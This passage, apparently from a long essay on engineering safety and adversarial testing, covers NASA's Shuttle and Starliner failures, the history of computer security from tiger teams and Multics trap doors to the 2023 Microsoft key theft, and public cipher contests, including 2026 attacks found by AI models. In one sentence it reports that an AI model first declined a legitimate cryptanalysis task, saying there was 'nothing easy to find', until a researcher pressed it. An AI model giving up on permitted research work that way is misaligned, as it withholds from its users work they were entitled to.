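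According to Vaughan, nobody knowingly broke a rule. The commission's members were angry that Mulloy had waived the launch constraint, because they thought waiving it meant ignoring it. At NASA a launch constraint required an extra review, and a waiver was the signed document that recorded the result. NASA's procedures also required engineers to judge whether the remaining risks were acceptable, so the words "acceptable risk", which shocked Feynman, appeared in the paperwork for parts all over the Shuttle.

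She gives two further reasons why the pattern lasted for years. Engineers as well as managers were used to trading safety against cost and schedule. One booster manager told her that he had spent far more time on parachutes than on O-rings, because a parachute failure meant losing an expensive booster at sea. The review process also unintentionally hid the problem from senior people. At the lowest level, engineers argued all day over thick packages of charts, but the top review covered only two pages in ten minutes.

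Vaughan is persuasive about the rules, but less so about how much the engineers agreed. She objects that the commission reported Leon Ray of Marshall as calling the joint's design unacceptable in a 1977 memo, when he had written that "no change" to the joint was unacceptable. But the commission's chapter on the joint's history quotes Ray's words correctly. It also quotes a 1979 memo, drafted by Ray and signed by a colleague, which called Thiokol's defence of the design "completely unacceptable". Roger Boisjoly, who had argued hardest against the launch, told Vaughan after reading her manuscript, "You make us sound like puppets."

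She also rejects Feynman's comparison of the launches to Russian roulette, because engineers had analysed the damage each time. Feynman knew about the analysis and thought it was poor. Both can be right, since the engineers could follow every procedure and still rely on a bad safety argument. NASA's rules required them to review the damage, but not to stop flying until they understood it.

### Columbia

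Foam insulation had been breaking off the Shuttle's external fuel tank and hitting the orbiter for 22 years. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that managers had come to see it as a "maintenance" issue, much as they had seen the cracked turbine blades. During Columbia's launch on 16 January 2003, a piece of foam hit the left wing in a strike that launch videos showed was unlike any before it.

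Engineers assigned to assess the damage wanted pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers refused to request them. The managers had decided that the strike was a maintenance problem long before anyone had analysed it, and they spent at least as much time checking that people followed the proper channels as finding out why anyone wanted a picture. They also believed, without having studied the question, that nothing could be done about serious damage. To get pictures, the engineers first had to show that they needed them, but they had no other way to show that the wing was damaged. Thiokol's engineers had faced the same burden of proof in 1986. Columbia broke up during re-entry on 1 February 2003.

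A few days later, Ron Dittemore, the Shuttle programme manager, held up a piece of foam at a press conference and discounted it as a probable cause. "We were comfortable with it," he said, as Vaughan recounts in *System Effects*.

The Columbia accident board concluded that NASA's culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam did. After Challenger, the presidential commission had called for a safety office with direct authority over safety throughout NASA. NASA created the office but did not give it that authority, and the safety staff at each space centre still got most of their funding from the projects they were supposed to check. Government auditors pointed this out in 1990, but NASA did not change it. The Shuttle's budget lost 40 per cent of its purchasing power in a decade. In 1999 a review team warned that the programme was using past success to justify accepting more risk.

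Vaughan explains in *NASA Revisited* that she worked for the board and wrote a chapter of its report, so the board's agreement with her does not independently confirm her theory. The findings about money and authority are better supported, since auditors had reported the same problems thirteen years earlier.

The board's main remedy was an independent technical authority, a body that controls the safety requirements and can refuse waivers regardless of the project's schedule or budget. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said board member Stephen Turcotte, as Warwick reported for FlightGlobal. SUBSAFE was one of the board's models, and NASA already knew about it. The *NNBE Progress Report* (NASA/Navy Benchmarking Exchange, 2003) dates a joint study of the Navy's methods to August 2002, and forty Navy staff were visiting the Kennedy Space Center the week Columbia launched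 from there.

The board also cited the Aerospace Corporation, which independently checks Air Force launches. Those launches failed 2.9 per cent of the time, compared with 14.6 per cent for commercial ones, though commercial rockets and payloads may have differed in other ways too.

An independent authority would probably have helped most on the night before Challenger, when Thiokol's engineers had nobody to appeal to outside the project. It might have helped less in earlier years. If Vaughan is right that engineers and managers agreed about the O-rings until that night, independent engineers with the same data might have signed the same waivers. They would also have needed money to run their own tests, which NASA's safety staff lacked.

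### Are such accidents inevitable?

The board drew on two rival theories about whether organisations can run dangerous technology safely. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Karl Weick developed high-reliability theory from studies of organisations with unusually few accidents, such as aircraft carriers. They hold that good design and management can make up for human error. If they are right, organisations that train constantly, welcome bad news and build in backups should be able to stay safe for a long time.

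Charles Perrow's normal accident theory is more pessimistic. It holds that some accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and in which trouble spreads too fast for people to stop it. Scott Sagan applied the theory to accidents and near misses with nuclear weapons, and added that organisations often have reasons not to learn from their mistakes. On this view, a good safety record will not last, and backups can cause accidents by making a system more complicated.

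Thresher fits Perrow's description fairly well, because a leak quickly led to the loss of electrical equipment, the reactor and propulsion. The Shuttle accidents fit it less well, because engineers had known about the O-rings and the foam for years. Better management could plausibly have prevented both accidents, as high-reliability theory implies. SUBSAFE's loss record also supports that theory, but its decline in the 1980s looks more like what Sagan would expect.

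The O-rings are a good example of a backup that made things worse. Thiokol had borrowed its joint from the Titan, a very reliable Air Force rocket with one O-ring per joint. To fit a second ring, Thiokol lengthened part of the joint, which made it more likely to bend under pressure. That bending could disable both rings. NASA nevertheless officially listed the joint as having a backup for the first five Shuttle missions.

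Three cases cannot settle the dispute, partly because each theory can explain almost any outcome. Perrow's supporters can say that a safe organisation has not had its accident yet, and their opponents can say that an unsafe one was never highly reliable. The board drew on both theories, taking its picture of a good safety culture from high-reliability theory and its warning about extra layers of protection from Perrow's. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability* criticises both sides for relying too much on redundancy to make systems safe. It recommends removing hazards or simplifying the system instead, so that engineers can prevent whole classes of accidents without predicting each one. Sandia's engineers had taken much the same approach with the strong and weak links in nuclear weapons.

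### Starliner

A more recent incident suggests that NASA's reforms after Columbia did not fully last. In June 2024 Boeing's Starliner capsule lost the ability to manoeuvre as it approached the International Space Station on its first flight with a crew. The two astronauts reached the station safely, but "we almost did have a really terrible day," said Amit Kshatriya, a senior NASA official, according to WOGX's *Boeing Starliner* (2026). NASA brought the capsule back empty, and the astronauts returned in a SpaceX capsule in March 2025, after more than nine months in space.

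In February 2026 NASA released an investigation of the Starliner capsule's crewed flight that blamed hardware failures, gaps in the capsule's qualification for flight, leadership mistakes and "cultural breakdowns". KQ2 reported that the investigation also found weaknesses in NASA's oversight of the contractor. The Columbia board had made a similar complaint about a 1996 contract that handed much of the Shuttle's safety work to a private company. Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator, said Starliner should not have flown with a crew when it did.

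Isaacman also reclassified the flight as a Type A mishap, NASA's most serious category. He said that NASA should have done so from the start, and blamed the delay on internal pressure to keep Boeing involved and flights on schedule, according to ClickOrlando's *NASA boss blasts Boeing, agency managers for Starliner's botched astronaut flight* (2026). It may have been easier for him to be blunt because the decisions were made before he took charge. Engineers were still looking for the technical root cause when NASA published the report, almost eighteen months after the capsule returned.

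## Attack teams and secure design in computing, 1967 to 2026

Computers in the 1960s were so expensive that their owners began to share them. A time-sharing computer works on one person's program for a fraction of a second and then moves on to the next, so many people at separate terminals can use it at once. This created a problem for the American armed forces. If a machine held secret files and some users had no security clearance, only software kept them from reading those files. In October 1967 the Pentagon set up a task force on the problem, chaired by Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation.

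A Defense Science Board task force reported its conclusions in *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970), usually known as the Ware report. The task force thought that existing technology could protect secrets in a closed system, where every user had a clearance and worked at a guarded terminal, but not in an open system, where uncleared users connected from unguarded terminals over ordinary lines. It also warned that software safeguards alone would not be enough, and that designers had to plan security for the system as a whole.

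The Pentagon classified the report, although its first page states that everything in it could be found in a well-stocked technical library. According to *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015), only organisations with the right clearances could get it at first. RAND reissued it for the public in October 1979, with Ware as editor.

### Why breaking and patching was not enough

By then tiger teams had been breaking into computers for years. In 1972 the US Air Force commissioned a second panel. James P. Anderson, an American consultant (not the Ross Anderson who wrote about Satan's computer), wrote its report, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972). The panel noted that no known tiger team had failed to break in. Designers of commercial systems had built controls to contain accidents and dismissed deliberate attack as unrealistic.

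The panel still doubted that tiger teams were a good way to test security. Their results depend on who is on the team, and a team's failure to find flaws does not show that a system has none. Repairing the flaws they do find does not make the system secure either. After one successful break-in, the owner and the manufacturer of a large system made more than 250 changes to it, which took six months and 10 to 15 person-years of work. A second team then broke in with less than a person-week of effort.

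Anderson's panel estimated what different kinds of repair would cost, and how much each would cost an attacker to overcome:

| State of the system | Cost to the owner | Cost of breaking in |
|---|---|---|
| As sold | Nothing | $3,000 |
| Known flaws repaired | $500,000 | $8,000 |
| Parts of it rewritten | $1.5 to 2.5 million | $100,000 to $250,000 |
| Redesigned from the beginning | $10 million | Attack blocked |

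By these figures, an owner who repairs known flaws spends $100 for every dollar added to the attacker's costs. The panel called patching "futile" as a way to keep users with different clearances apart on one machine. The figures in the last row of the table were hopes, since nobody had yet built such a system. But the panel also estimated that the Air Force was wasting about $100 million a year by buying separate computers and clearing people who did not otherwise need clearance, so even an expensive redesign looked worth the money.

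### The reference monitor

The panel wanted designers to build the operating system around a reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use a file, a device or another program, the monitor checks whether the person running it has permission for that kind of use, such as reading or writing. If not, it refuses. The panel set three requirements:

- Nobody can tamper with the monitor.
- Every access goes through it.
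- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

A Honeywell computer of the time met none of the three requirements. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But a program that wanted to read a file had to call the operating system, most of which ran with that check switched off, so some accesses bypassed it. If the operating system is counted as part of the monitor, then the monitor had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and several teams had already shown that they could subvert it.

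The reference monitor is an early example of what Yudkowsky calls deep security. The owner of such a system relies on a small part of its code working, rather than on hundreds of thousands of instructions containing no exploitable mistake. The owner must still assume that the computer correctly identifies its users, that the hardware works, and that the people who write the monitor are honest. The panel therefore wanted programmers with security clearances to write the monitor in a secure place.

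### Breaking into Multics

The most promising system to rebuild in this way was Multics, which a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had designed in 1965 with security as a main goal. It divided programs into eight "rings" with different privileges and kept its core in the innermost one. The Air Force asked Honeywell, which sold Multics, to strengthen it for a computer centre in the Pentagon, but Honeywell replied that Multics was already secure enough.

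Two Air Force officers, Paul Karger and Roger Schell, set out to show otherwise. Both had worked on Multics at MIT, and Schell had managed the 1972 study for the Air Force. In their 1974 evaluation of Multics, they looked for one weakness each in the hardware, the software and the operating procedures, and found more than three in all. *Thirty Years Later* (Karger and Schell, 2002) reprints the evaluation with a commentary.

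A program found the hardware flaw by testing the machine's protections once a minute for 1,100 hours. No part failed during the tests, but the program found by chance a sequence of instructions that let a user read or change data without any permission check. Honeywell said informally that its engineers had introduced the flaw while modifying the MIT machine, and had then made the same modification everywhere else.

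With flaws like this, Karger and Schell could overwrite the part of memory where Multics recorded a user's identity, then act as the system's administrator while the list of current users still showed their real names. They could also read a file, change it, and reset the dates that would have revealed the change. The password file held only scrambled passwords, the precaution that Yudkowsky's dialogue recommends, but a colleague worked out how to reverse the scrambling. The attacks took about 257 hours of work, not counting the time spent reversing the scrambling, and $1,560 of computer time.

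They also planted a trap door, a hidden feature that lets its author past the defences. It did nothing until a program gave it a 72-bit password, and then that program could read or change anything in the core's memory. There are about 4.7 × 10²¹ such passwords, so a tester trying a billion a second would need about 150,000 years to try them all. Karger and Schell had told Honeywell about this trap door, so the company removed it before it could spread.

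They then put a harmless change, one instruction short of a working trap door, into a newer Multics machine at MIT. Honeywell unknowingly passed it on to customers, including the Pentagon. The 1974 report contained a hint about the change, but nobody found it until about a year later, when it caused an odd error during a security audit at General Motors. Tiger teams had already shown that outsiders could break in, and this experiment showed that an attacker could also get the manufacturer to deliver the weakness.

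The report described a version that is even harder to detect, in which the attacker alters the compiler, the program that turns a programmer's code into machine instructions. The altered compiler adds a trap door whenever it compiles the operating system, and adds the alteration to any new copy of itself. Reading the source code of either program would then not reveal the attack. Ken Thompson, who co-created the Unix operating system, later built such a compiler for an early version of Unix and described it in a 1984 lecture.

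Karger and Schell concluded that Multics was much better than its competitors but still not secure. They thought the Pentagon could use it, with some improvements, where every user had at least a Secret clearance. Opening it to uncleared users would require rebuilding it around a small core, or security kernel, that people could verify. Honeywell, MIT, the Air Force and the MITRE Corporation began that work, but in August 1976 an Air Force command ordered its own computer security programme to stop. Karger and Schell recall that the work was going well and was cheap by military standards, and that users in three armed services supported it.

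### Principles for designers

In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, who had both worked on Multics, published "The Protection of Information in Computer Systems". Saltzer had served on Ware's task force. Schroeder is the co-author of the three-message protocol that Lowe broke in 1995. Their paper set out eight design principles that computer security courses still teach:

- *Economy of mechanism.* Keep the design small and simple.
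- *Fail-safe defaults.* Refuse access unless somebody has granted it.
- *Complete mediation.* Check every access.
- *Open design.* Do not rely on keeping the design secret. This is Kerckhoffs's principle, and cryptographers later extended it by inviting the public to attack proposed ciphers.
- *Separation of privilege.* Require two keys where possible, as with the two people needed to fire a nuclear weapon.
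- *Least privilege.* Give each user and program only the access that the job requires.
- *Least common mechanism.* Minimise what users have to share.
- *Psychological acceptability.* Make protection easy to use, so that people use it correctly.

Most of these principles limit the damage a mistake can cause. For example, a program with little access can do little harm even if an attacker takes it over. The last principle is about people, like those in the German air force who used their improved Enigma reflector incorrectly.

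### Why the market chose otherwise

Karger and Schell argued in 2002 that security had got worse since Multics. Their best evidence was the buffer overflow, then one of the most common software flaws. In a buffer overflow, a program copies more data into a space than the space can hold, and the excess overwrites adjacent memory, sometimes with an attacker's instructions. Multics had almost no such flaws. Its programmers used a language in which every piece of text had a maximum length, and its hardware prevented data from being run as instructions. Many later systems used C, a language in which programmers have to check for themselves that data fits.

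Multics was also smaller. In 1973 its core took up about 628 kilobytes, which people then considered very large. In 2002 a sample set of security rules for one version of the Linux operating system was more than two and a half times that size, not counting Linux itself.

Karger and Schell were not neutral, since each had helped design one of the security kernels they cited as proof that better systems were possible. Shapiro reports a similar complaint from Earl Boebert in *Extracting the Lessons of Multics*, but Boebert was not neutral either, having worked on Multics. Still, Karger and Schell's technical comparisons are specific enough to check, and the kernels they described did exist.

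Manufacturers told Karger and Schell that customers would not pay for strong security, and customers replied that no mainstream product had ever offered it. Both may have been right, because buyers could not easily tell a secure product from an insecure one. The Pentagon ran a machine without noticing that it contained a planted change, and a customer with less expertise had little chance of detecting one. If buyers cannot see the difference, a manufacturer that spends more on security has to charge more for a product that looks the same.

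Buyers could see features, price and release dates, and strong security made all three worse. The design for the Multics security improvements dates from December 1973, but government evaluators did not certify the improved system until 1985, partly because the government first had to write a standard, the Orange Book. Other manufacturers sold security improvements as optional extras. Many application developers for those systems did not know the extras existed, so their programs often did not work with them. Honeywell avoided this problem by shipping its improvements to every Multics customer.

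Designers had also misjudged who the attackers would be. When small single-user computers arrived, there seemed to be nobody to protect the user from. People later connected those machines to the internet, which changed the threat model, but the software was already in use.

### Microsoft learns the habit

Microsoft sold much of that software. In January 2002, after a year of damaging computer worms, its founder Bill Gates emailed every employee about what he called Trustworthy Computing. When the company had to choose between adding features and fixing security problems, he wrote, "we need to choose security". Microsoft then stopped most work on Windows for about two months while its programmers took security training and searched old code for flaws.

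In 2004 Microsoft made this kind of security work compulsory through the Security Development Lifecycle. Teams had to write threat models during design, use tools that search code for dangerous patterns, and pass a final security review before release. Steven Lipner, a member of the 1972 panel, led the effort. Microsoft reported fewer serious flaws in Windows Server 2003 than in Windows 2000 over similar periods after release. Microsoft counted the flaws itself, and the count depends on how hard people look. Still, a fall is to be expected after so much work, and it is better evidence than most companies have offered for their security programmes.

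The Lifecycle aimed to reduce the number of mistakes in a very large system, which had little in common with the security kernel's aim of making most mistakes harmless. The Lifecycle also dealt mainly with how programmers wrote new software, whereas the company's most embarrassing failure involved an old key and a decision about how to run a service.

### The stolen signing key

When someone logs in to an online service such as email, an identity system checks the password and issues a token, a short digital statement of who the user is, signed with a secret key. The mail service checks the signature and opens the mailbox without seeing the password. Anyone who steals the key can therefore create a valid token for any user the key covers.

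In May and June 2023 a hacking group linked to the Chinese government used a stolen Microsoft key to read mail at 22 organisations and in 503 related personal accounts. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China, and the group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel of officials and outside experts that investigated major computer intrusions.

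Two protections should have limited the damage. One was to replace signing keys regularly, so that a stolen key would soon stop working. Microsoft had automated this for its business customers but still replaced the keys for consumer accounts by hand. After a major outage linked to that manual process in 2021, it stopped replacing the consumer keys altogether. An old key causes no trouble until somebody steals it, and Microsoft had no alarm to warn anyone that a key was getting old, so a key from 2016 still worked in 2023.

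The other protection should have stopped consumer keys from opening business accounts. Microsoft had begun to publish both kinds of key in one place at customers' request, but had not properly updated the software that distinguished them. The mail service checked that a signature was genuine, but not that the key had any authority over the account. The British bank whose cash machines accepted one customer's PIN with another's account number had made much the same mistake.

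The State Department, not Microsoft, detected the intrusion, using an alert that its staff had written and nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi". The alert relied on a log of mailbox access that Microsoft supplied only to customers with a more expensive licence. Most victims did not have that licence, and Microsoft could not give them records of what had already happened.

The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the intrusion "should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft had investigated 46 theories of how the thieves got the key and confirmed none. In September 2023 it announced that the key had probably leaked in a file saved after a system crash. It soon realised that it had no evidence of such a file, but did not correct the statement until March 2024, after repeated questions from the board. The board recommended that Microsoft consider putting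 new features aside until it had substantially improved security, which is roughly what Gates had done in 2002.

The board based its verdict partly on how Microsoft's cloud competitors protected their keys, but the main facts came from Microsoft, which cooperated fully. It is less clear that a good culture had decayed everywhere, because Microsoft had designed the consumer identity system more than 20 years earlier and the reforms of 2002 may never have changed it much.

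### The record since, and the loss of the board

Microsoft responded to the board's report by enlarging the Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security programme it had announced in November 2023. Outsiders have little evidence to judge it by. In February 2026 Microsoft appointed Hayete Gallot as head of security. NDTV's *Top Microsoft Executives Replaced In Major AI Overhaul* relays a report, based on unnamed sources, that Gallot replaced several senior executives, cut hundreds of jobs and gave priority to AI security products. Microsoft declined to comment. Securing Microsoft's own systems is separate from selling security products, and the report does not show that it suffered.

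On 12 November 2026 Microsoft's email and office services began to fail around the world, and the outage continued into the next day. *Single Point of Everything; 4 Important Questions*, a post from Purdue University's security research centre CERIAS, counts this as a security failure, partly because Saltzer and Schroeder listed denial of use among the things that security should prevent. But they meant denial by someone unauthorised, and Microsoft saw no sign of an attack. The company had started to reverse a network change made at about the time the trouble began, but had not named a cause when the post appeared on 13 November. The outage is weak evidence about whether Microsoft could now stop a key thief, but better evidence that a single fault can still reach customers everywhere at once, as a mistaken configuration change did in October 2025.

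The Cyber Safety Review Board will not investigate the outage. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members in January 2025, and the board has not met since. CERIAS points out that any American account of the outage will now come from Microsoft, which made the changes and holds the records. Regulators in Britain, the European Union and Australia can ask Microsoft for more information, but may not publish the answers.

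The board could compare a company's public statements with evidence from victims, rivals and government agencies, and publish the result. It could not set requirements or stop a release, so it was never an independent technical authority of the kind the Columbia investigators wanted. Without the board's questions, Microsoft's customers might have gone on believing that the company knew how it had lost the key.

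### When patching is enough

Selling software first and patching it later is still sensible for most programs. A company that delayed a photo editor for two years to verify its code would lose customers to a rival, and the flaws it removed might never have hurt anyone. Updates cost very little to send out, and millions of users find problems that no test team would. The Anderson panel was writing about military secrets and hostile spies, so its word "futile" does not apply to a photo editor.

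But the policy works only if the first failure does limited damage, somebody notices it, and the repair arrives before many attackers exploit the flaw. The key theft did not meet the first two conditions. No repair could undo the spies' reading of the emails, and Microsoft did not notice the theft until a customer complained. Trap doors are worse, because their designers mean them to go unnoticed. And if the Goldsboro bomb had exploded, no repair could have undone the damage.

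Patching has also become harder to keep up with because AI tools find flaws so quickly. Microsoft's monthly updates fixed 974 flaws in September 2026, a record 1,413 in October and 1,093 in November. CERIAS attributes the surge in reports to forty years of postponed engineering work. The totals do not mean Microsoft's software is getting worse.

Hasty patches can cause failures themselves. *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times, attributes a string of failures at banks, airlines, federal agencies and technology companies that November to patches for flaws discovered by AI. Experts quoted in Infostart's *Kínos lépésre kényszerült a Fehér Ház* (2026) thought a link was likely, while an intelligence official attributed the failures to unrelated maintenance and technical changes. The homeland security secretary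 told lawmakers that investigators had seen nothing connecting the failures, according to CBS News' *White House national cyber director leaving his post, official says*. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because companies rushing out separate patches could cause separate outages.

Verifying a whole system has so far cost too much for almost anyone, although CERIAS expects AI tools to make it cheaper. Designers can instead keep the parts that protect everything else small, examine those very thoroughly, and patch the rest. Microsoft's mail service may be far too large to verify, but the part that decides whether to accept a token can be kept small enough. The same hacking group had targeted identity systems at other companies in 2009 and 2011, and the board found that every other major cloud provider had since worked to redesign its systems to resist key theft.

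## Open cipher contests and planted false signals, 1973 to 2026

Publishing a design, as Saltzer and Schroeder recommended, makes it safer only if someone capable then attacks it. Since the 1990s, cryptographers have invited such attacks by holding contests in which anyone can enter a cipher or try to break the entries. Physicists searching for gravitational waves had no opponents of that kind, so they let a few colleagues plant false signals in their data.

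### The Data Encryption Standard

In 1973 the US National Bureau of Standards began looking for a cipher to protect unclassified government and commercial data. It chose an IBM design from around 1974 and adopted it in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES). The bureau published the algorithm, in keeping with Kerckhoffs's principle, but not the reasons for its design. DES scrambles a message in 16 rounds, and each round uses eight tables, called S-boxes, that replace one group of bits with another. IBM would not explain how it had chosen the numbers in the tables.

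The NSA had worked on the S-boxes with IBM. According to an encyclopaedia article in the digital library SolarSPELL, it had also tried to get the key shortened from 64 bits to 48, and the two sides compromised on 56. Outsiders suspected that the agency had hidden a weakness in the S-boxes that only it could use.

They got their first good evidence in 1990, when Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a method called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker obtains the encryptions of many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way. In each round of the cipher, some input differences produce particular output differences more often than they would by chance. By following the most likely chain of differences through the cipher, the attacker can work out bits of the key used in the last round. In *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, Biham and Shamir reported breaking a version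 of DES with only eight rounds in a few minutes on a personal computer. The full cipher was much harder to break, and its S-boxes resisted the attack much better than random tables would have.

Coppersmith revealed in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that IBM's designers had known of differential cryptanalysis and built in safeguards against it. An attacker using the method needs more than 10¹⁵ bytes (a million gigabytes) of chosen text. According to Schneier's *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*, the designers kept their knowledge secret because disclosure would have weakened America's advantage over other countries in cryptography. Shamir then challenged Coppersmith to say that he had found no stronger attack since, and Coppersmith did not answer.

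The suspicions about the S-boxes were therefore mostly unfair, but nobody outside could have known that for 17 years. Other designers kept making ciphers without the safeguards, and the same attack broke FEAL, a Japanese cipher from 1987. The real weakness of DES was publicly known. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman had complained in 1977 that its 56-bit key, with about 7 × 10¹⁶ possibilities, was too short. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours.

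### An open contest for its successor

When the bureau, by then renamed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sought a replacement in 1997, it instead invited cipher submissions from around the world and required entrants to explain their designs. Fifteen entries qualified, and the teams behind them had the skill to break each other's ciphers and a reason to try. *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (Bernstein, 2023) cites an estimate from this contest that an entry had about a one in three chance of a public break within a year.

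In 2000 NIST chose a cipher by two Belgians, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, which became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in 2001. The American government could adopt a foreign design because it did not have to rely on the designers' claims. After 25 years, no public attack on the full cipher is close to practical.

### Sixty-nine entries

A large quantum computer, if anyone builds one, could break the public-key methods that protect most internet traffic. In 2016 NIST called for replacements, and in 2017 it posted 69 complete entries. Daniel Bernstein, a cryptographer who helped design several of them, later counted how many had been broken. He considered an entry broken if the smallest version its designers proposed was known to be easier to break than AES with a 128-bit key.

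| Group of entries | Number | Broken by November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All first-round entries | 69 | 33 (48%) |
| Unbroken when the first round ended in January 2019 | 48 | 12 (25%) |
| Unbroken, and chosen by NIST for the second round | 28 | 10 (36%) |
| Unbroken, and left out by NIST | 20 | 2 (10%) |

Twenty of the 33 were broken by attacks that somebody had demonstrated or that required almost no computation. In a less serious break, one entry missed the target by a factor of about 2⁷, but the attack would still require far too much computation to carry out.

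The last two rows reflect badly on NIST, whose choices did worse than the entries it rejected. Bernstein calculates that random picks would have done this badly less than 1% of the time, and suggests that NIST may have favoured fast schemes over safe ones. He has also sued NIST over its records, so he is hardly neutral. He admits that the calculation treats each break as independent, but four of the ten failures came from one line of attack and two more from another. Counting each of those lines once leaves six failures, which would be much less striking. Attackers may also have worked harder on the schemes NIST had chosen.

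### Rainbow and SIKE

Two of the broken schemes had advanced far in the contest. Rainbow, a digital signature scheme from 2005, had survived for about 17 years and was one of the last three candidates for a signature standard. In early 2022, Ward Beullens of IBM published *Breaking Rainbow takes a weekend on a laptop*, which described an attack that recovered a secret key in 53 hours on an ordinary laptop.

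SIKE, a method for agreeing on a secret key, relied on an idea from 2011. Two parties, Alice and Bob, start from the same elliptic curve, a kind of equation whose solutions can be added together. Each follows a secret route through an enormous network of related curves and publishes the curve where it ends. An eavesdropper who knows only the first and last curves has to find the route between them, which still appears to be very hard. But Alice and Bob can reach a shared secret only if each also publishes where their route sends two particular points on the starting curve. Researchers had used these points to attack unusual versions of the scheme, but nobody had used them to break SIKE itself.

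On 5 July 2022 NIST advanced SIKE to a fourth round. Before the end of the month, Castryck and Decru (2022), in *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*, had broken it. Their attack uses a theorem that Ernst Kani had published in 1997, 14 years before the scheme existed:

1. Guess the first few steps of Bob's secret route.
2. Use the guess and the extra points to join two curves into a more complicated object, and follow that object through a chain of calculations.
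3. Look at the end of the chain. If the guess was right, Kani's theorem guarantees that the object splits into two curves again. If it was wrong, it almost never does.
4. Keep the correct guess and move on to the next steps of the route.

As with Enigma, the number of possible keys was a poor measure of SIKE's security. In the smallest version, Bob's key is one of 3¹³⁷ possibilities, or about 2 × 10⁶⁵, but the basic attack needs only about 300 tests because the attacker can confirm each piece of the key separately.

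The attack took 62 minutes on a single processor core, and less than 21 hours against the largest version. Sutherland (2022) reports in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH* that it also solved a $50,000 challenge set by Microsoft in under five minutes. Later improvements cut the time for the largest version to 11 seconds. Google and Cloudflare had tried SIKE on real web traffic in 2019, but only alongside an established method, so an eavesdropper would have had to break both.

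### What survival is worth

A cipher that survives attack is more likely to be sound, because many unsound ones fail early. In the post-quantum contest, cryptanalysts broke 30% of the entries during the first round, which lasted just over a year. They then broke 25% of the survivors over almost five years, or about 6% a year, roughly one-fifth of the first-round rate. Still, few people would want to protect medical records for decades with a cipher that had a 6% chance of failing each year.

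These are averages, and a scheme's age is a poor measure of how hard anyone has tried to break it. SIKE lasted 11 years partly because few people knew the relevant mathematics. Nobody can infer what secret attackers can do from a scheme's survival against public attacks, either. The NSA and IBM knew about differential cryptanalysis some 16 years before Biham and Shamir published it.

A reputation for strength can also deter attackers, as SIGABA's deterred the Germans. Something similar happened in 2026, when Anthropic asked its Claude Mythos Preview model to look for new attacks on AES. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the model at first declined on the grounds that there was "nothing easy to find", but it found a new attack after a researcher repeatedly told it to keep trying.

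### The standards meet AI attackers

By June 2026, NIST's *PQC Standardization Process* (2017), a regularly updated web page, listed three finished standards, all published in August 2024: ML-KEM for establishing shared keys, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA for signatures. A fourth, for the signature scheme Falcon, was still in preparation. In March 2025 NIST had also selected HQC as a backup for ML-KEM, and SecurityWeek expected the final version in 2027.

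ML-KEM, ML-DSA and Falcon all depend on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. NIST opened another contest for digital signatures in 2022 to avoid relying too heavily on lattices. *Status Report on the Second Round of the Additional Digital Signature Schemes* (Moody, Alagic and colleagues, 2026) announced nine third-round candidates in May 2026. The third round was to last about two years, according to The Quantum Insider's *NIST Advances Nine Post-Quantum Signature Algorithms to Third Round* (2026).

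HAWK, the only lattice scheme among the nine, lasted about two months. Its security depended on how hard it is to find a hidden transformation between two lattices. Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had shown that a certain kind of symmetry would reduce this to a problem of about half the size, but they had no usable symmetry. Claude Mythos Preview found one, and on 28 July Anthropic published an attack that cut the work of breaking HAWK's small test version from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. The Hacker News' *Claude AI Just Cracked a Post-Quantum Test Scheme* (2026) reports that the released program takes about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. For the smallest version meant for real use, the estimate fell from 2¹⁵⁰ steps to 2¹⁰⁸, which is still impractical.

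Doubling the key size would have restored the lost security but reduced HAWK's efficiency, which was its main attraction. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken*. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that a separate team using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 attacked HAWK by a different mathematical method.

Human experts had reviewed HAWK for two years. The model needed about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing, with occasional advice from a researcher who did not specialise in lattices. The cryptographer Matthew Green points out in *some notes about anthropics new results* (Cryptography Engineering, 2026) that the attack used known tools more thoroughly and needed no fundamentally new mathematics. If that is typical, a scheme's survival before 2026 is weaker evidence of security than it seemed, because it partly reflects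 how few specialists there were and how little time they had.

The same exercise did not break AES. The model made the best known attack on a seven-round version 200 to 800 times faster, but AES with a 128-bit key has ten rounds, and even the improved attack requires 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages. The model took about a week to find the improvement, and two researchers then spent nearly a month checking it. Green expects such checking to be the main bottleneck for now. The HAWK attack was easier to check, since anyone could run the program and see whether it forged a signature.

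On 30 November Anthropic published four more papers, including a quantum attack on the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The attack outperforms older methods only at sizes far larger than those in use. According to Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy*, even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would not be enough to break the smallest versions of the two standards. Rumours before the release had frightened people. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi complained of an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and asked why outsiders like him had to reassure the public.

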